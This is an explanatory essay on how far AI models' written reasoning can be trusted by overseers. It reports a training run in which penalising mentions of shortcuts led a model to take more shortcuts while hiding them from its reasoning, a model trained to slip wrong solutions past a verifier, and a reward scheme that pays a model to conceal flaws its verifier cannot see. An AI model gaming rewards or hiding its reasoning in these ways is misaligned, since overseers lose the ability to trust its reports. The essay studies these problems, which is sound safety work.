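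A model's claims about what it did are easier to check than its claims about why it did it. If a model says it ran a test, a reviewer can check the log. The closest thing to a log of its reasons is the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) cautions against relying on it.

Training can make this record less reliable. Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the figures are in the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

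| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. The comparison covers only two runs, but it makes it likely that the penalty changed what the model wrote.

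Lightman and colleagues hoped that process supervision would be safer than rewarding final answers, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Google's result suggests a limit to this, because a reward for steps that look right can change the written steps without changing what the model does. Google treats the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still train the finished argument, which the model writes for reviewers after it finishes reasoning.

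Written reasoning may also become a smaller part of a model's total reasoning. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model was to use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. Reviewers can check a proof from such a model as easily as any other, but they would find it harder to confirm the model's account of its own motives.

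### Training models to write checkable arguments

Training on verdicts can also help reviewers. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that were both correct and convincing to a smaller model, the verifier. As training went on, people with little time became more accurate at judging the solutions. The team also trained a version to get wrong solutions past the verifier, and people became less accurate at judging those. So making arguments easy to check helps when training also rewards correctness. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that the verifiers in such experiments learn from known correct answers, which are missing where people most need help.

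Shao and colleagues tried to make their model candid about its own errors. It writes a proof and then scores it, and its reward is

0.76 × (the verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (a score for the self-assessment).

The score for the self-assessment depends on how closely the model's own score matches the verifier's, and on whether the problems it reports are real. If the format is correct and the model's comments get full marks for quality, the rewards are as follows:

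| Proof | Model calls its proof perfect | Model gives its proof a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the verifier gives it a 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier finds | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The model earns more reward by admitting a flaw that the verifier can detect, but loses almost a quarter of its reward by admitting one that the verifier can't. The second case may be rare in DeepSeek's system, where the model that writes the proofs starts as a copy of the verifier and probably misses the same flaws. It would be more common if people gave the verdicts and the model understood the subject much better than they did.
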